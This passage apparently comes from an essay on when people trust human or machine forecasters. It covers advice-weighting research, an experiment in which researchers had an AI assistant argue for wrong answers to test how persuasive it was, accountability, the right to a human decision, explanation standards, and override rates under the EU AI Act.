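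Information about accuracy changes some people's minds, but not everyone's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, examined 129 datasets and found that information suggesting how good the advice was was the only factor they tested that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference when given relevant information. They may have ignored the evidence or wanted something other than accuracy.

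*Worse Than Human?* (2022) also found in survey experiments that people tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. Some people may therefore use a human forecaster out of habit, without ever having formed a view about whether humans are better.

### Trusting a machine because it is a machine

Trusting a machine too much can increase forecast error as much as trusting it too little. Suppose a machine's yes-or-no answers are right 80% of the time. A user who gives them a 95% chance of being right and a user who gives them a 65% chance each add 0.15², or 0.0225, to the best achievable Brier score.

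Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answers to argue for. In the first four discussions, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

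In one experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the assistant changed the participant's mind.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participant saw the correct answers after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
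| Participant saw no correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be chance. People used the assistant's track record when they could see it, but they couldn't tell from the conversations alone whether the assistant was reliable. Someone who discusses a forecast for 2040 with a chatbot is in the same position as the people in the bottom row, because they won't learn the correct answer for years.

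Much of the persuasion came from the assistant's arguments. When it stated an answer without defending it, it changed people's minds only 17% of the time across all conditions, compared with 42% in conversation. The results therefore show that people trust a fluent argument too much, but not how much the word "AI" adds to that trust. The experiment also doesn't show how often people accept bad forecasts in ordinary use, because the researchers made the assistant argue for false answers.

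In another experiment, participants discussed the questions with either an AI or a person. After the discussion, participants agreed with the AI advisor 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with an AI recognized it as one. The AI's messages were about four times as long, so participants may have agreed with it more often because it gave them more information.

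Participants in that experiment saw the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, they agreed with the AI 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% of the time if it had been right on two. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 2015 experiments, too, people changed their opinion of the machine after seeing its record but hardly changed their opinion of the human. People may judge machines' mistakes too harshly, but they also seem to learn too little from other people's records.

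A human expert who doesn't know enough to answer a question may hesitate or contradict themselves. Lange points out that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure, so users may come to think of them as infallible. Users can get a warning sign by asking the system the same question several times. If its forecasts range from 5% to 40%, that is a reason not to put much trust in any one of them.

People with private information can trust a machine too much at some times and too little at others. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research in which such people weighed AI advice naively. For example, someone who always moves halfway toward the machine's forecast will trust it too much on the one Friday they know Professor Glotz has a broken leg, and perhaps too little on all the other Fridays.

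### Reasons that do not concern accuracy

A person can accept that the machine is more accurate and still want a human involved. If that means using a source whose Brier score is 0.02 worse, the average cost by the earlier formula is about $1,000 for each decision with $100,000 at stake. Accountability or fairness may be worth that much, but people can often have them without giving up the better forecast.

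An organization can hold a named person accountable for each decision and still let that person use a machine's forecast. Someone who makes a reckless forecast can lose their job or face a lawsuit. These penalties can't apply to a program, but they can apply to the official who decides to rely on it.

Naming someone as responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee that they control it. Lee and colleagues describe fieldwork by the sociologists Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court. When staff there adopted algorithmic tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and accountable parts of the organization. The person who signs the decision may then have little influence over how the tool works or when colleagues use it.

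People also want to be able to question a forecaster. They can ask a human why the forecast is 30% and what would change it, while a points table shows them only the points. Current AI systems also answer such questions. Questioning is most useful when it brings out a claim that the user can check. Jones and colleagues' experiments show that a forecaster's skill at defending a number is weak evidence that the number is right.

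A stronger claim is that people have a right to a human decision when the outcome seriously affects them. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they are made solely by automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered several justifications for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the demand that the state treat them as individuals. Huq concluded that none of them supports a general right, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

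A right to a human decision doesn't imply a right to a human forecast. A defendant may deserve to face a judge who is capable of mercy, and this is a good reason to have a judge pass sentence. But a judge can accept a risk score and still be lenient, as the Virginia judges may have been with young defendants.

The last reason is to preserve people's forecasting skill, which an organization can do by having a few people forecast alongside the machine while still acting on the better forecast. Using a less accurate human forecast just to give someone practice would expose the people affected by the decision to more errors.

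### Is there a double standard for explanations?

People often demand an explanation from a machine that they wouldn't demand from a human. John Zerilli and colleagues criticized this double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Human decisions are opaque too. A judge can give reasons for a ruling, but nobody can inspect the thinking that produced it, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that mattered. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if we accept this kind of explanation from a judge, we shouldn't require a machine to reveal its inner workings in much more detail.

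In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard under which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they apply it to automated transportation. This is plausible because a detailed explanation of a car crash is much more useful when software was driving. The manufacturer can use it to fix every car that runs the same software, whereas learning exactly why a person misjudged a bend helps correct that driver at most. The software's mistake may also be easier to explain, because engineers can replay its decision with one input changed.

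Both sides have a point, because explanations serve different purposes. It makes sense to demand more explanation from a machine than from a person when repairing a forecasting system used by thousands of people, but not when choosing between two forecasters with long records on the right kind of question. A director who accepts a human's record without an explanation should accept the machine's too. When the records are short or the question is unfamiliar, the director needs reasons from both, because the records are weaker evidence.

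### A legal power to override

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

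The article allows overseers to override a machine's output, but they still need a reason to do so in a particular case. An overseer who reads a hiring score, looks for missing facts, finds none and follows the score has exercised oversight just as much as one who finds a mistake and overrides the score.

This makes it hard to judge from the number of overrides whether oversight is real. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a competent overseer catches half of its mistakes. The overseer should reverse about 25 outputs in 1,000, so no reversals at all would strongly suggest that nobody was checking them. In a batch of 20, though, a competent overseer would find nothing to reverse about 60% of the time. An employer who required at least one reversal per batch, to prove that a human was in charge, would push overseers to reverse correct outputs.
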